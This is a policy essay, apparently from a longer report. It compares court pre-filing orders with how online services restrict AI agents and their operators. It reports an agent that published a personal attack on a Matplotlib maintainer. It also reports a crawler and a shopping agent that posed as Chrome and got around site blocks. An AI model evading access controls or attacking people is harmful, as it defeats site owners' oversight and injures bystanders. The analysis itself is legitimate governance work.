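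The operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reviewing the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had been pretending to be an agent. A project that had to settle this before acting could wait indefinitely, but it could much more easily establish that the account had posted a link to a personal attack on a maintainer.

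Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that the public could still see what had happened. A service that deletes an account for abuse may destroy the best evidence for its decision, which the person it restricted may also need.

### Cloudflare tests Perplexity's crawler

Cloudflare, which helps websites block unwanted automated visitors, keeps a list of bots it has verified. In August 2025, it removed the AI company Perplexity from the list based on tests that Cloudflare published.

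In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues investigate complaints from customers that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had forbidden it. The customers had used robots.txt, a file in which a site sets rules for crawlers, and had also blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity openly identified. To test the complaints, the team bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all crawling and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. They then asked Perplexity about the sites, and it gave detailed answers about their content.

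Cloudflare traced these visits to software that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and switched internet addresses when a site blocked it. Cloudflare estimated that this software made 3 to 6 million requests a day across its customers' sites, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. Corral and colleagues also ran the test on ChatGPT. Its crawler stopped when robots.txt forbade access, and also when robots.txt allowed access but the site showed a block page.

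Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken someone else's traffic for Perplexity's. According to The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a browser service for AI agents that it used only occasionally. It also said its agents fetched pages only when a user's request required them.

The reply may be correct about the volume, since Cloudflare identified the hidden crawler partly through machine learning, which outsiders cannot easily check. But a mistake about the total would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on the new test sites. If it fetched them through BrowserBase, it was still getting around the block. People can reasonably disagree about whether a ban on crawlers should cover a page that a user requested, but ChatGPT was also answering a user's question in the comparison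 test, and its crawler stopped.

Corral and colleagues mention no warning to Perplexity before the removal and no procedure for appeal. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest, since it had just begun letting websites charge AI companies for crawling. Publishing the method was a useful safeguard because others could try the test themselves. They would have had to do so quickly, because Cloudflare expected the crawler's behaviour to change as soon as the post appeared.

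### How often do services get it wrong?

Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026) gives the scale of Wikipedia's bans in its title. A total like this indicates how much work moderation takes, but not how many bans were mistakes.

To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many people appealed, how many succeeded and why. The reasons matter because not every reversal corrects an error. Google's automated unban covered people who had ignored the rules as well as people who had misunderstood them, so counting every restored account as an error would overstate Google's mistakes. Counting only successful individual appeals would understate them, since some people give up. The user who reported the second ban on 1 April posted in a thread about unanswered appeals. An unanswered appeal should count separately from one that a reviewer has considered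 and refused.

### Scoring the cases against court orders

None of the four cases has all the features of a well-made court order. In the table, which scores each service's response, "partly" means the safeguard existed but was incomplete.

| | Specific acts on record | Notice and a chance to reply | Limited to the abuse | Graduated steps and an end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia and TomWikiAssist | Yes, in the public edit history | Partly: editors asked questions first, but later closed the talk page | Partly: the block covered all articles but at first left the talk page open | Partly: two steps, no end date |
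| Google and OpenClaw users | No, judging by users' accounts | Partly: users report no warning, but could appeal afterwards | Disputed: Google says it cut off only Antigravity | Partly: many users got access back, but on no fixed date |
| Matplotlib and MJ Rathbun | Yes, in the public discussion | Yes | Yes: Shambaugh rejected one contribution | Partly: a warning came before any ban, and no ban followed |
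| Cloudflare and Perplexity | Yes, in published tests | No sign of either before the removal | Mostly: Cloudflare removed verified status and blocked the hidden crawler | No |

The services that already worked in public provided the best evidence for their restrictions. Wikipedia and Matplotlib didn't have to compile a special file, because their ordinary discussions and edit histories served as one. Google had the traffic data to identify accounts, so it could presumably have told each subscriber which tool or requests had caused the suspension. Services have reason to withhold some detail, because explaining exactly how they detect abuse helps people avoid detection, but Google could have named the type of tool without explaining how it had found it.

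Notice is harder to judge by the court standard, because a service that is losing capacity every minute can't wait two weeks for written objections, as Judge Real did with the Ringgolds. Alberta's temporary measures, under which a judge restricts a person first and hears them soon afterwards, are a fairer comparison. Google's appeal form could have provided that later hearing if it had told people what they had done and given them space to answer.

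How narrow a restriction could be depended partly on how the service had built its accounts. Matplotlib could refuse one piece of code. Some Google users feared for their email because it was on the same account as the restricted service. Where the service allows it, an operator can reduce this risk by giving an agent its own account, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

The biggest gap in these restrictions is the lack of an end date. Google restored its subscribers' access after many of them complained together, and it had a reason to keep them because they were paying customers. An operator with one blocked agent has much less influence, so a fixed review date would help that operator more than the hope of a mass reversal.

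## Does anyone lose a right when an AI agent is cut off?

Courts are careful with pre-filing orders because these orders limit a constitutional right, as the Ninth Circuit stressed in *Ringgold-Lockhart*. A service that closes an agent's API access is usually just ending a contract, so it may fairly question why it owes the operator warnings, reasons or review dates, all of which cost it money.

### The agent has no claim of its own

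A person who can't go to court has no alternative, because only a court can make a binding order against an unwilling opponent. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971), which involved people on welfare who could not afford about $60 in court costs for a divorce. Only the state could end their marriages, so it had to let them file without paying. Two years later, in *United States v. Kras*, the Court refused to waive a $50 bankruptcy fee for a man who could not pay it, reasoning that a debtor can, at least in theory, negotiate with creditors instead. Justice Stewart dissented, arguing that bankruptcy was the only effective way for someone with no money to escape debt.

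API access comes from an agreement. The service writes the terms and often reserves the power to end access, but its competitors may sell something similar. If the service ends access wrongly, a refund may make up for much of the loss, whereas a litigant who misses a filing deadline can lose a valid claim permanently.

The agent has no legal standing. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". A legislature could change this without giving software the rights of a human being. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up, so courts could penalise an agent that has no right to vote. The paper compares this to maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it if its owners do not come forward to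 defend it.

The comparison supports the objection, because the owners lose the ship and they get the chance to appear in court. Leibo and colleagues are particularly interested in agents that outlive their owners or whose owners nobody can find. Cutting off such an agent would wrong nobody, unless other people had come to rely on the agent.

### What people can lose

Suppose a woman sells second-hand books on an online marketplace, and her agent lists new stock and answers buyers. If the marketplace blocks the agent by mistake, she can do the work herself, more slowly. If it closes her account, she also loses her customer ratings and perhaps most of her income. The contract may allow either, and businesses often lose suppliers without a hearing. Her loss is a good reason to tell her what the agent did and let her fix it, but it doesn't give her a right to stay on the marketplace.

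The case for procedural protections is stronger when someone needs an agent to reach a public body. A man who cannot use a keyboard might rely on an agent to fill in his council's housing forms. If the agent misreads an error message and submits the same form 30 times, and the council blocks it, he may be unable to apply for a home.

He is entitled to reach the council, but not necessarily through this agent. The Florida appeal court that required a lawyer's signature in *Avery* also held that disability law did not entitle the litigant to use AI. The council could give him a phone number instead, as long as someone answers it and can complete the form. The Connecticut court similarly stopped a plaintiff from filing electronically but continued to accept paper, though that would not help a man who can't handle paper either.

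Private services can also be hard to replace. The bookseller could move to a smaller marketplace, but if few buyers use it, that alternative is as theoretical as the one the Court offered Kras. The US Constitution gives her little protection because it mainly restrains governments. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, but Facebook could still ban them under its own rules.

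### Can Amazon keep out a customer's agent?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon when a user asks it to. Amazon (2025) wrote in a letter to Perplexity that Comet had passed itself off as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had refused to make its agent identify itself. By Amazon's account, Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

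Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported Amazon's argument that Perplexity was trespassing, and that using code instead of a lockpick made no difference. A trial judge found the question close but ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep the Assistant out. Stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

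An earlier ruling seemed to favour Amazon. The Ninth Circuit had found Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook users had given it permission. So a user's consent does not always protect the company that acts for them.

The judges distinguished that case because of how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The browser on the user's own computer then contacts Amazon. Rijo reports that the judges found the clearest description of this in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others who supported Perplexity. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court held that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

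At the June hearing, one of the judges asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The court avoided having to answer by treating the Assistant as a tool.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law, which is criminal as well as civil, might make it a crime for a customer to use an agent. The Supreme Court had expressed a similar concern in *Van Buren v. United States*. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recounts the Court's warning that treating every breach of a computer-use policy as a crime would criminalise a great deal of ordinary behaviour.

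The Ninth Circuit did not give anyone a right to use an AI agent on Amazon's site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left other claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service for users.

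Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider. According to MLex's (2026) summary, Amazon argued that website owners are in the best position to guard against rogue agents. The court refused on 10 September.

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that customers who send Muse to shop there now see a message saying that an unauthorised agent breaks the conditions they agreed to. The new complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on how Comet connects.

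A site can therefore try to block an agent that a user has authorised, and may forbid such agents in its terms. In the Ninth Circuit, the site probably can't use hacking law against the company behind an agent that works like Comet. The appeals court did not decide whether Amazon can hold Perplexity liable on other grounds.

Muse may be in a weaker position than Comet under hacking law. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta's computers may contact Amazon's directly. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a post on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, advises companies to avoid such direct contact. Drawing the line at whose computer contacts Amazon is odd, since both agents could buy the same product for the same customer.

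### Who has the better case?

Amazon's best argument is about security. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details, which would make the agent hard to tell from a thief with a stolen password. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

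But a diner can usually choose another restaurant more easily than a shopper can replace Amazon, where the shopper already has an account. Amazon also has a financial reason to prefer human visitors. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, and Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", MediaPost reported. Civil liberties groups warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would also discourage public-interest journalism and research that use automated tools, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

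Contract law may create its own problems. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says people could face serious legal trouble if they had to check that they had permission to visit each website. He accepts that site owners need the power to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

Requiring agents to identify themselves seems reasonable and puts little burden on honest operators. In 2025, Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to be open about what they were, but it has since asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether. An agent that identifies itself and causes no trouble may still be shut out, because a service doesn't need a record of abuse to exclude it.

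### Europe's rule on repeated misuse

The statute closest to a vexatious-litigant law for online services is Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and did not write it with AI agents in mind.

Article 23 applies to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information for their users and make it public. The Act exempts most small businesses from this part of the rules. The Act defines a platform's user as a natural or legal person, so if an agent misuses a platform, the rules apply to the person or company behind it.

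The article's first paragraph requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must warn them first, and the suspension must last for "a reasonable period of time". Under the Act's introduction, content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could tell that it is illegal without any real analysis. This test resembles the English label "totally without merit".

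The second paragraph is closer to a pre-filing order. Platforms must let people report illegal content and complain about the platform's own decisions. Some people abuse these channels, for example by repeatedly reporting a competitor's products. If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded reports or complaints, the platform must stop processing them for a reasonable time, again after a warning. This paragraph does not require the platform to close the person's account, so they may still be able to post and shop. But unlike a pre-filing order, the suspension blocks valid reports along with unfounded ones.

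The third paragraph tells platforms how to decide. They must assess each case individually, promptly, carefully and objectively, and consider at least four things:

1. how many manifestly illegal items or unfounded reports the person submitted in a given period;
2. what proportion these made up of everything the person submitted in that period;
3. how serious the misuse was, including its consequences;
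4. what the person intended, where the platform can tell.

The number of unfounded reports and their share of the total can rank agents differently. Suppose a photographer's agent searches for stolen pictures and sends 4,000 reports in a month, of which 200 are manifestly unfounded. Another agent sends 60 reports, of which 54 are unfounded. The first has sent almost four times as many unfounded reports, but they are only 5% of its total, compared with 90% for the second. California's threshold of five lost cases in seven years ignores the share of cases lost, so it treats someone who lost five cases out of six the same as someone who lost five out of fifty.

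A small proportion of bad reports doesn't settle the matter, because 200 of them could still do a lot of damage. A report that removes a shop's bestselling product in the week before Christmas is worse than dozens that a moderator dismisses at a glance. The wording on intention is also useful for agents. A platform should consider the operator's motive if it is known, but can act without working out whether the operator planned the abuse or just left the agent running.

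Under the fourth paragraph, platforms must explain their policy clearly in their terms. They must give examples of what they consider when deciding whether something is misuse and how long a suspension should last.

Article 23 sets no number for "frequently" and no maximum for a "reasonable" suspension. It also would not have helped much with Wikipedia, Google, Matplotlib or Perplexity's crawler. TomWikiAssist, for example, broke a rule about bots, but its articles were not manifestly illegal. Even so, Article 23 weakens the objection that only courts need this kind of procedure, because EU law already requires private companies to give a warning, judge each case separately and limit the length of a suspension, even for people who keep posting illegal material.

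### How much procedure does each kind of service owe?

Courts and public bodies should follow most of the court model. Before they block an agent, they should tell the person behind it what it did and let them reply. If the agent is doing damage, they can block it first and hear the person within days, as Alberta's courts do in the best cases. They should also check that the person has another working way to reach them, and let someone who wasn't involved in the decision review it.

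Dominant platforms owe less than this, but more than most contracts provide. The bookseller should get a warning that names the offending requests, a suspension with an end date, and an appeal to a person who can overturn it. A better test than size for which platforms this should cover is whether the person could realistically get the same thing elsewhere. Size is convenient, and the Digital Services Act already has extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a huge platform may have several good competitors, while a small website may be the only place to book a berth in a particular harbour.

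If these duties required a platform to give reasons for removing a misbehaving agent but not for banning all agents, it might ban them all. The proposal in *Delegation Rights* avoids this by requiring platforms both to follow a procedure when removing an agent and to admit certified agents. Requiring a company to admit agents is a heavy demand, and it is easier to justify for a marketplace that sellers can't avoid than for one shop among many.

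An ordinary private service, such as a hobby forum or a weather API with a dozen competitors, needs very little procedure for blocking an agent. If it had to hold a hearing for every blocked agent, it might stop admitting agents or shut down. It should give the operator a short reason, refund any unused payment and provide an address for reporting mistakes. If the weather API blocks an agent by mistake, the operator can use a competitor while waiting for a correction.

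## Who should be restricted: the agent, its operator or the model provider?

A pre-filing order names a human being, and court staff can check that name against each new filing. Apart from the occasional pseudonym, as in *Re Dunstan*, the name will still refer to the same person next year. A service that wants to restrict an AI agent may have only a credential, which can reveal little about who runs the agent.

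Suppose a hotel-booking site has 8,000 accounts, each used by an agent that runs on the same AI model, and a travel company operates 40 of these agents. One of the company's agents starts reserving hundreds of rooms a night and cancelling them just before the deadline, so other guests find the hotels full. The site could block that agent, all 40 of the company's agents, or every agent that runs on the model. Blocking every agent on the model would shut out 7,960 accounts belonging to other operators.

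The site's logs may not show whose fault it is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold adds extras such as tools and memory. The provider makes the model, but the operator usually chooses the harness and scaffold. The travel company may have told its agent to hold rooms until prices fell, or a faulty harness may be repeating reservations that have already gone through. The model may also have produced the tactic when the company asked only for the cheapest room.

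### Blocking the agent

Blocking one credential requires the least evidence, because the site only has to show what that credential did. It also harms the fewest bystanders, unless many people share the agent. But the company can give the same software a new credential, or move the job to one of its 39 other agents.

Sometimes a service can't single out one agent to restrict. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a Chinese identity system in which an agent can create helpers that sign requests with its own key. The helpers' requests look exactly like the parent's, so a service that blocks the key stops the parent and all its helpers without knowing which one misbehaved.

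Leibo and colleagues extend their comparison with ships to agents whose operators nobody can trace. They suggest that a court could seize such an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, such as an official registration or a cryptographic key, so that people could find it and enforce a decision against it.

### Blocking the operator

Restricting the operator is more likely to deal with the cause, because the operator can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove a tool or switch the agent off. It also stops the travel company from passing the job to another of its agents. But it restricts the company's other 39 agents too, and they may be making ordinary bookings for travellers who have done nothing wrong.

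The site can avoid much of that harm by restricting a type of request instead of closing the company's accounts. It could stop all 40 agents from making free reservations but still let them pay for rooms outright. Before going further, the site should have evidence connecting the other agents to the abuse, such as a second agent taking over the reservations after the first block. The first *Ringgold-Lockhart* order failed partly because it restricted a son over state cases he had played no part in.

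Consumer assistants make the operator harder to identify. Perplexity supplies its shopping assistant, but the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* focused on the shopper who uses it. Amazon should restrict a shopper who uses the assistant to make fraudulent returns. But if the assistant hides that it is an AI agent on every visit, the problem lies with Perplexity, and restricting individual shoppers would be pointless.

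### Blocking the model

Blocking every agent that runs on a model is very hard to justify by one operator's conduct. It may also not work, because a website often can't tell which model an agent uses, and the operator can switch to another model.

When agents from many unrelated operators start misbehaving in the same way, the model may be the cause. The site should first check its own pages, since a confusing error message could make hundreds of agents resubmit the same form. If the problem is in the model, the provider can fix it for everyone, so a detailed report to the provider will probably do more good than a block.

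Unlike the booking site, a provider can also close the travel company's account with the provider, which would affect the company's agents on every site, however many new accounts they opened there. But the company might lose its customer-service and payroll software too, even though the dispute was only about hotel rooms. And if the company has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, the provider has no account to close.

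### Lawyer, client or pen?

Courts have had to decide whom to restrict when one person files documents for another. Lawrence Schonbrun was a lawyer who often objected to class-action settlements, in which one agreement settles the claims of a whole group. He usually argued that the opposing lawyers' fees were too high. In a disability-access case against a golf resort, he objected for William Winocur without showing that Winocur belonged to the group, then missed the hearing. Three weeks later, the trial judge barred Schonbrun from objecting to any disability settlement in that district without permission and a declaration from his client.

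In *Weissman v. Quail Lodge Inc* (1999), the Ninth Circuit overturned a vexatious-litigant order against a lawyer. It held that lawyers appearing for a client cannot be vexatious litigants, because they are "acting as an attorney and not as a litigant". It had found no earlier case in the circuit in which a court had imposed such an order on a lawyer.

Schonbrun could still be punished in other ways. A judge can sanction a lawyer for bad faith or frivolous filings, or start disciplinary proceedings, and can suspend the lawyer from appearing in that court. Either way, the lawyer must get notice and a hearing, and Schonbrun had received neither. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to make clear which power he was using if he tried again to punish him.

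An agent, like a lawyer, acts for someone else and has some freedom in how it does so. This suggests that a service should not punish one operator for what the same software did for another. The trial judge in *Ringgold-Lockhart*, citing *Weissman*, made a similar distinction when he restricted Nina Ringgold's own lawsuits but let her keep representing clients.

Punishment affects lawyers and agents differently. A lawyer can refuse to file a hopeless claim partly for fear of losing their licence, income and reputation. An agent has no livelihood to lose when its credential is revoked, and any resulting loss falls on the operator.

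Unlike a client, an agent rarely has a grievance or stands to gain from winning. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the Matplotlib volunteer, is a possible exception, but a human operator could have stopped it.

An agent is probably best understood as acting for its operator as a lawyer acts for a client, except that it can't be punished because it has nothing to lose. Banning only the agent would leave the operator free to use another, so a service should direct any lasting restriction at the operator. It should also block the agent when it needs to stop the damage quickly, since an agent can keep acting while its operator is asleep.

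Clients shouldn't escape restrictions by acting through someone else. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Tavizon* (2004), a prisoner without a lawyer complained that the government had sought a filing restriction against him but not against his co-defendant, who had a lawyer. The court disagreed, citing *Weissman*. *Weissman* explains why the lawyer was exempt, but not why the co-defendant should be. Three years later, the same court upheld a restriction against Molski, who had a lawyer in all his cases.

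### Why abusers return as newcomers

A restriction on an operator can last only if services can recognise that operator again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last known to be claiming that she was dying of AIDS.

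Their paper analyses this problem as a game. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

When players can't change their names, the others can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so cheating leaves a player worse off. But if new names are free, a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return under a new name. The other players could all stop cooperating permanently after a single betrayal, but then one malicious player, or one who pressed the wrong key, could end cooperation for everybody.

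A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a good record. This makes a new name worth less than an old one with a clean history, which gives players a reason to keep their names and behave. It also punishes people who really are new. If players stay for ten rounds on average, the dues reduce the total gains from full cooperation by about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better while names remain free.

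A service might set a low rate limit for new accounts or ban them from risky actions, because a new account may belong to someone returning after a ban. Honest operators with new accounts then face the same restrictions.

### When a good reputation increases the temptation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies the same problem in markets where agents handle other people's money. In its model, an agent's reputation depends on its ratings and the length of the record behind them, and a better reputation brings in more business. In each period, the agent can do the work honestly and earn a fee, or steal some of the money it handles and start again with a poor reputation or a new name.

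An agent with a long, excellent record has more future income to lose, but customers also trust it with more money that it could steal. Which effect is stronger depends on the fee, the share of that money it can steal and how much future income is worth today.

A small change in how much an agent values future income can determine whether a good reputation helps keep it honest. In a simplified calculation with figures from the paper's simulations, an agent can steal 70% of the money it handles or earn a 6% fee on it. If income one period from now is worth 90% as much as income today, a permanent stream of fees on $100 of business is worth $60 now ($6 divided by 0.10), while stealing brings in $70, so extra business makes theft more tempting. If income one period from now is worth 95% as much, the fees are worth $120, which is more than the agent could steal.

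Under the model, closing an account can also be a real punishment. An abuser who keeps the account with a lower rating keeps part of its track record, which makes cheating more attractive than if the abuser had to start from nothing. But closing the account only helps when it had a valuable record, because an operator who opened an account yesterday to send spam loses almost nothing.

### What a deposit changes

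Returning under a new name can be profitable, as an invented example shows. An operator gains 50 by abusing a service, which then closes the account. A new account costs 1, and the limits on newcomers cost the operator 20 in lost business. The operator is still 29 ahead, so it has a reason to repeat the abuse. If the service required a deposit of 40 for each account and kept it in cases of abuse, the operator would lose 11 instead.

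| | No deposit | Deposit of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the abuse | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of a new account | −1 | −1 |
| Cost of newcomer limits | −20 | −20 |
| Lost deposit | 0 | −40 |
| Result for the abuser | +29 | −11 |

The deposit makes abuse unprofitable only if the service usually catches it. If the service catches half of all abusers, those caught lose 61 and the rest lose nothing, so abuse still brings in an average of 19.5. The deposit would have to exceed 79 to remove the profit.

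Honest newcomers also spend 1 on the account and lose 20 to the newcomer limits, and now they must find another 40 for the deposit. They get the deposit back when they leave but can't use it in the meantime, and someone with only 25 to spare can't join at all. If the service wrongly keeps one honest deposit in 20, honest operators lose an average of 2 each, though the unlucky ones lose the whole 40.

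A larger deposit could be better for honest newcomers who can afford it. If the service required a deposit of 60 and dropped the newcomer limits, an abuser would still lose 11 overall, but an honest newcomer would no longer lose 20 in business. Friedman and Resnick similarly point out that entry fees let a community trust newcomers but keep some people out. A fee that poorer people can afford may also be too small to deter the richest.

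Deposits may lower the quality of honest agents' work. Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits make extra business less profitable for honest operators, who then put the same effort, or possibly less, into the quality that attracts it. This result comes from a model that assumes the agents always stay honest, but it is still a good reason to keep deposits no larger than needed to deter abuse and to pay interest on them.

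Somebody also has to decide when an operator loses a deposit. If a service keeps the money, it profits each time it finds abuse, so it should give forfeited deposits to a charity or another outside body.

### Requiring agents to name their operators

A service could make identity resets much harder by requiring every agent to carry proof of who operates it. If the travel company opened 100 new accounts, the booking site would recognise them all as the company's. According to He and colleagues, leading vendors of agent-identity systems already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement and link each agent to a verified person or organisation.

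The drawback is that individuals and small businesses must reveal their legal identity to every site their agents visit and every company they deal with. Some of those sites and companies will use the information for their own purposes. If someone's agent asks questions on a forum for people with HIV, a leak of that person's identity could do far more harm than the spam the rule was meant to prevent. Some abusers would still evade the rule by setting up a new company or paying someone else to register.

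### Open registries and invented reputations

Another approach gives every agent a permanent public record but lets anyone create one. ERC-8004, a proposed standard, works this way. It went live in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. One registry lists agents, another records feedback about them, and a third records checks on their work.

The number of registered agents is a poor guide to the number of operators. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, whose figures run to September 2026, counted 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered about 1.2 agents each, which is consistent with people opening many addresses to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A service that banned one address at a time could easily miss an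 operator who used many addresses, but it could block dozens of agents at once if they shared an address.

The feedback is even less reliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that one feedback record is enough to invent a reputation, and that it costs $0.0027 on the Base blockchain and $0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, one reviewer had left 1,181 records for the same agent. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that, on every blockchain measured, a single top score would lift the typical rated agent above 90, a plausible threshold for trust.

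Fake feedback also makes deposits less effective. In the invented example, an abuser who could buy a good reputation for almost nothing would avoid the newcomer limits, save nearly 20, and still be about 9 ahead after losing the deposit of 40.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends accepting feedback only from real transactions, grouping reviewers whose money comes from the same source, and limiting how much each group can affect a score. This could mistakenly group strangers together, because a single cryptocurrency exchange may fund thousands of unrelated accounts. *AgentValve* proposes limiting payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to a group. An abuser then could not raise the limit by creating fake agents that vouched for each other, however many there were.

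### Cutting off a person without naming them

China's system tries to hold operators accountable without revealing their identities to services. It was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, and registration is voluntary under current law. An employee of the company that helped build the system wrote about it with co-authors from Chinese state bodies, two of which help run it.

An individual first proves their identity, including through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to another state body, the State Information Center, which links the number to each of the person's agents. Neither body alone can therefore match a person to their agents. When a website requires proof, the agent shows that a verified person is behind it without revealing who. To find the name, a legal authority must get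 the reference number from the center and take it to the ministry.

This privacy makes a website's bans easier to evade. If a site bans one agent, the person behind it can register another, and the site can't connect the two. The center can link all of that person's agents and cut them off without learning the person's name. Sites that check credentials would then reject the agents' next requests.

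He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch" and ask who should be allowed to use it. The rules let the center act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, though nothing technical prevents it from acting alone. The paper leaves open which agencies qualify, whether a block covers existing agents or only new ones, how a person could appeal, and whether anyone will publish figures on its use. Until these questions are answered, the switch is much too powerful for a dispute with one website, because it could stop a person's agents on every site that requires the credential. Such a block would be far broader than the order the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Ringgold-Lockhart*.

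The privacy is also limited, because the state can compel both bodies to hand over their halves without telling the person. Abusers can pay or coerce someone else to take the face check, and one check is enough to register any number of agents. An investigation would then lead to that person instead of the abuser.

Friedman and Resnick proposed letting each person get only one permanent identifier per community, unrelated to their real name, which would suit a single service better. They explain the cryptography with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A person seals a chosen identifier inside and signs the outside. The issuer checks that the person has not had an identifier before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the paper inside. The issuer knows that the person has an identifier but not which one.

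If all of an operator's agents on the booking site had to carry the same identifier, the site could restrict every one of them without learning the operator's name or affecting the agents' work elsewhere. The operator would lose some privacy, because the site could link everything those agents did there. People could also still pay others to register for them. The biggest danger is a mistaken ban. Today, someone whom a site bans unfairly can often open another account. A permanent identifier would prevent this, so the site would have to offer an appeal that works.

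## What record of examples should justify restricting an agent?

A service that restricts an agent needs a record of examples that the agent's operator can respond to, like a judge's list of a litigant's filings. An ordinary server log is not enough, because it records each request but not why anyone objected to it.

An entry should list the time, the credential, the request, the rule broken, the harm and any earlier warning, with evidence for each. The invented entry below is about the travel company whose agent reserved hotel rooms in bulk and cancelled them just before the deadline.

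| | What the site records | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Reserved on 3 November 2026, 02:14 to 02:31; cancelled on 12 November at 17:52 | Server log |
| Credential | API key ending 4F2C, which the site issued to the travel company | Registration record; the key on each request |
| Request | 212 free reservations at three Lisbon hotels for 13 November, all cancelled eight minutes before the deadline | Reservation and cancellation numbers |
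| Rule broken | Every reservation must be for a named traveller; all 212 gave the name "A. Guest" | The site's terms on that date; the booking forms |
| Harm | The three hotels appeared full for nine days, and 31 rooms stayed empty on 13 November | Availability history; statements from the hotels |
| Warning given | Email of 29 October about 90 similar reservations | Copy of the email; delivery receipt |

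The company can dispute any line of this record. It might reply that someone stole the key, that the rooms were for a conference whose guest list was late, or that the warning went to an employee who had left. It might admit the reservations but argue that these hotels never fill in November, so the 31 rooms would have stayed empty anyway. The evidence column also makes someone at the site check each entry before relying on it. A column like this might have alerted Judge Real that his list of 21 filings included a motion he himself had granted.

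The site has only part of the record of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator may need to explain an agent's behaviour, including its instructions, the outside content it read, its written reasoning and any errors in its tools. The operator or the model provider holds most of this. The site has the agent's requests and the replies it sent back, including any error messages, and should keep both.

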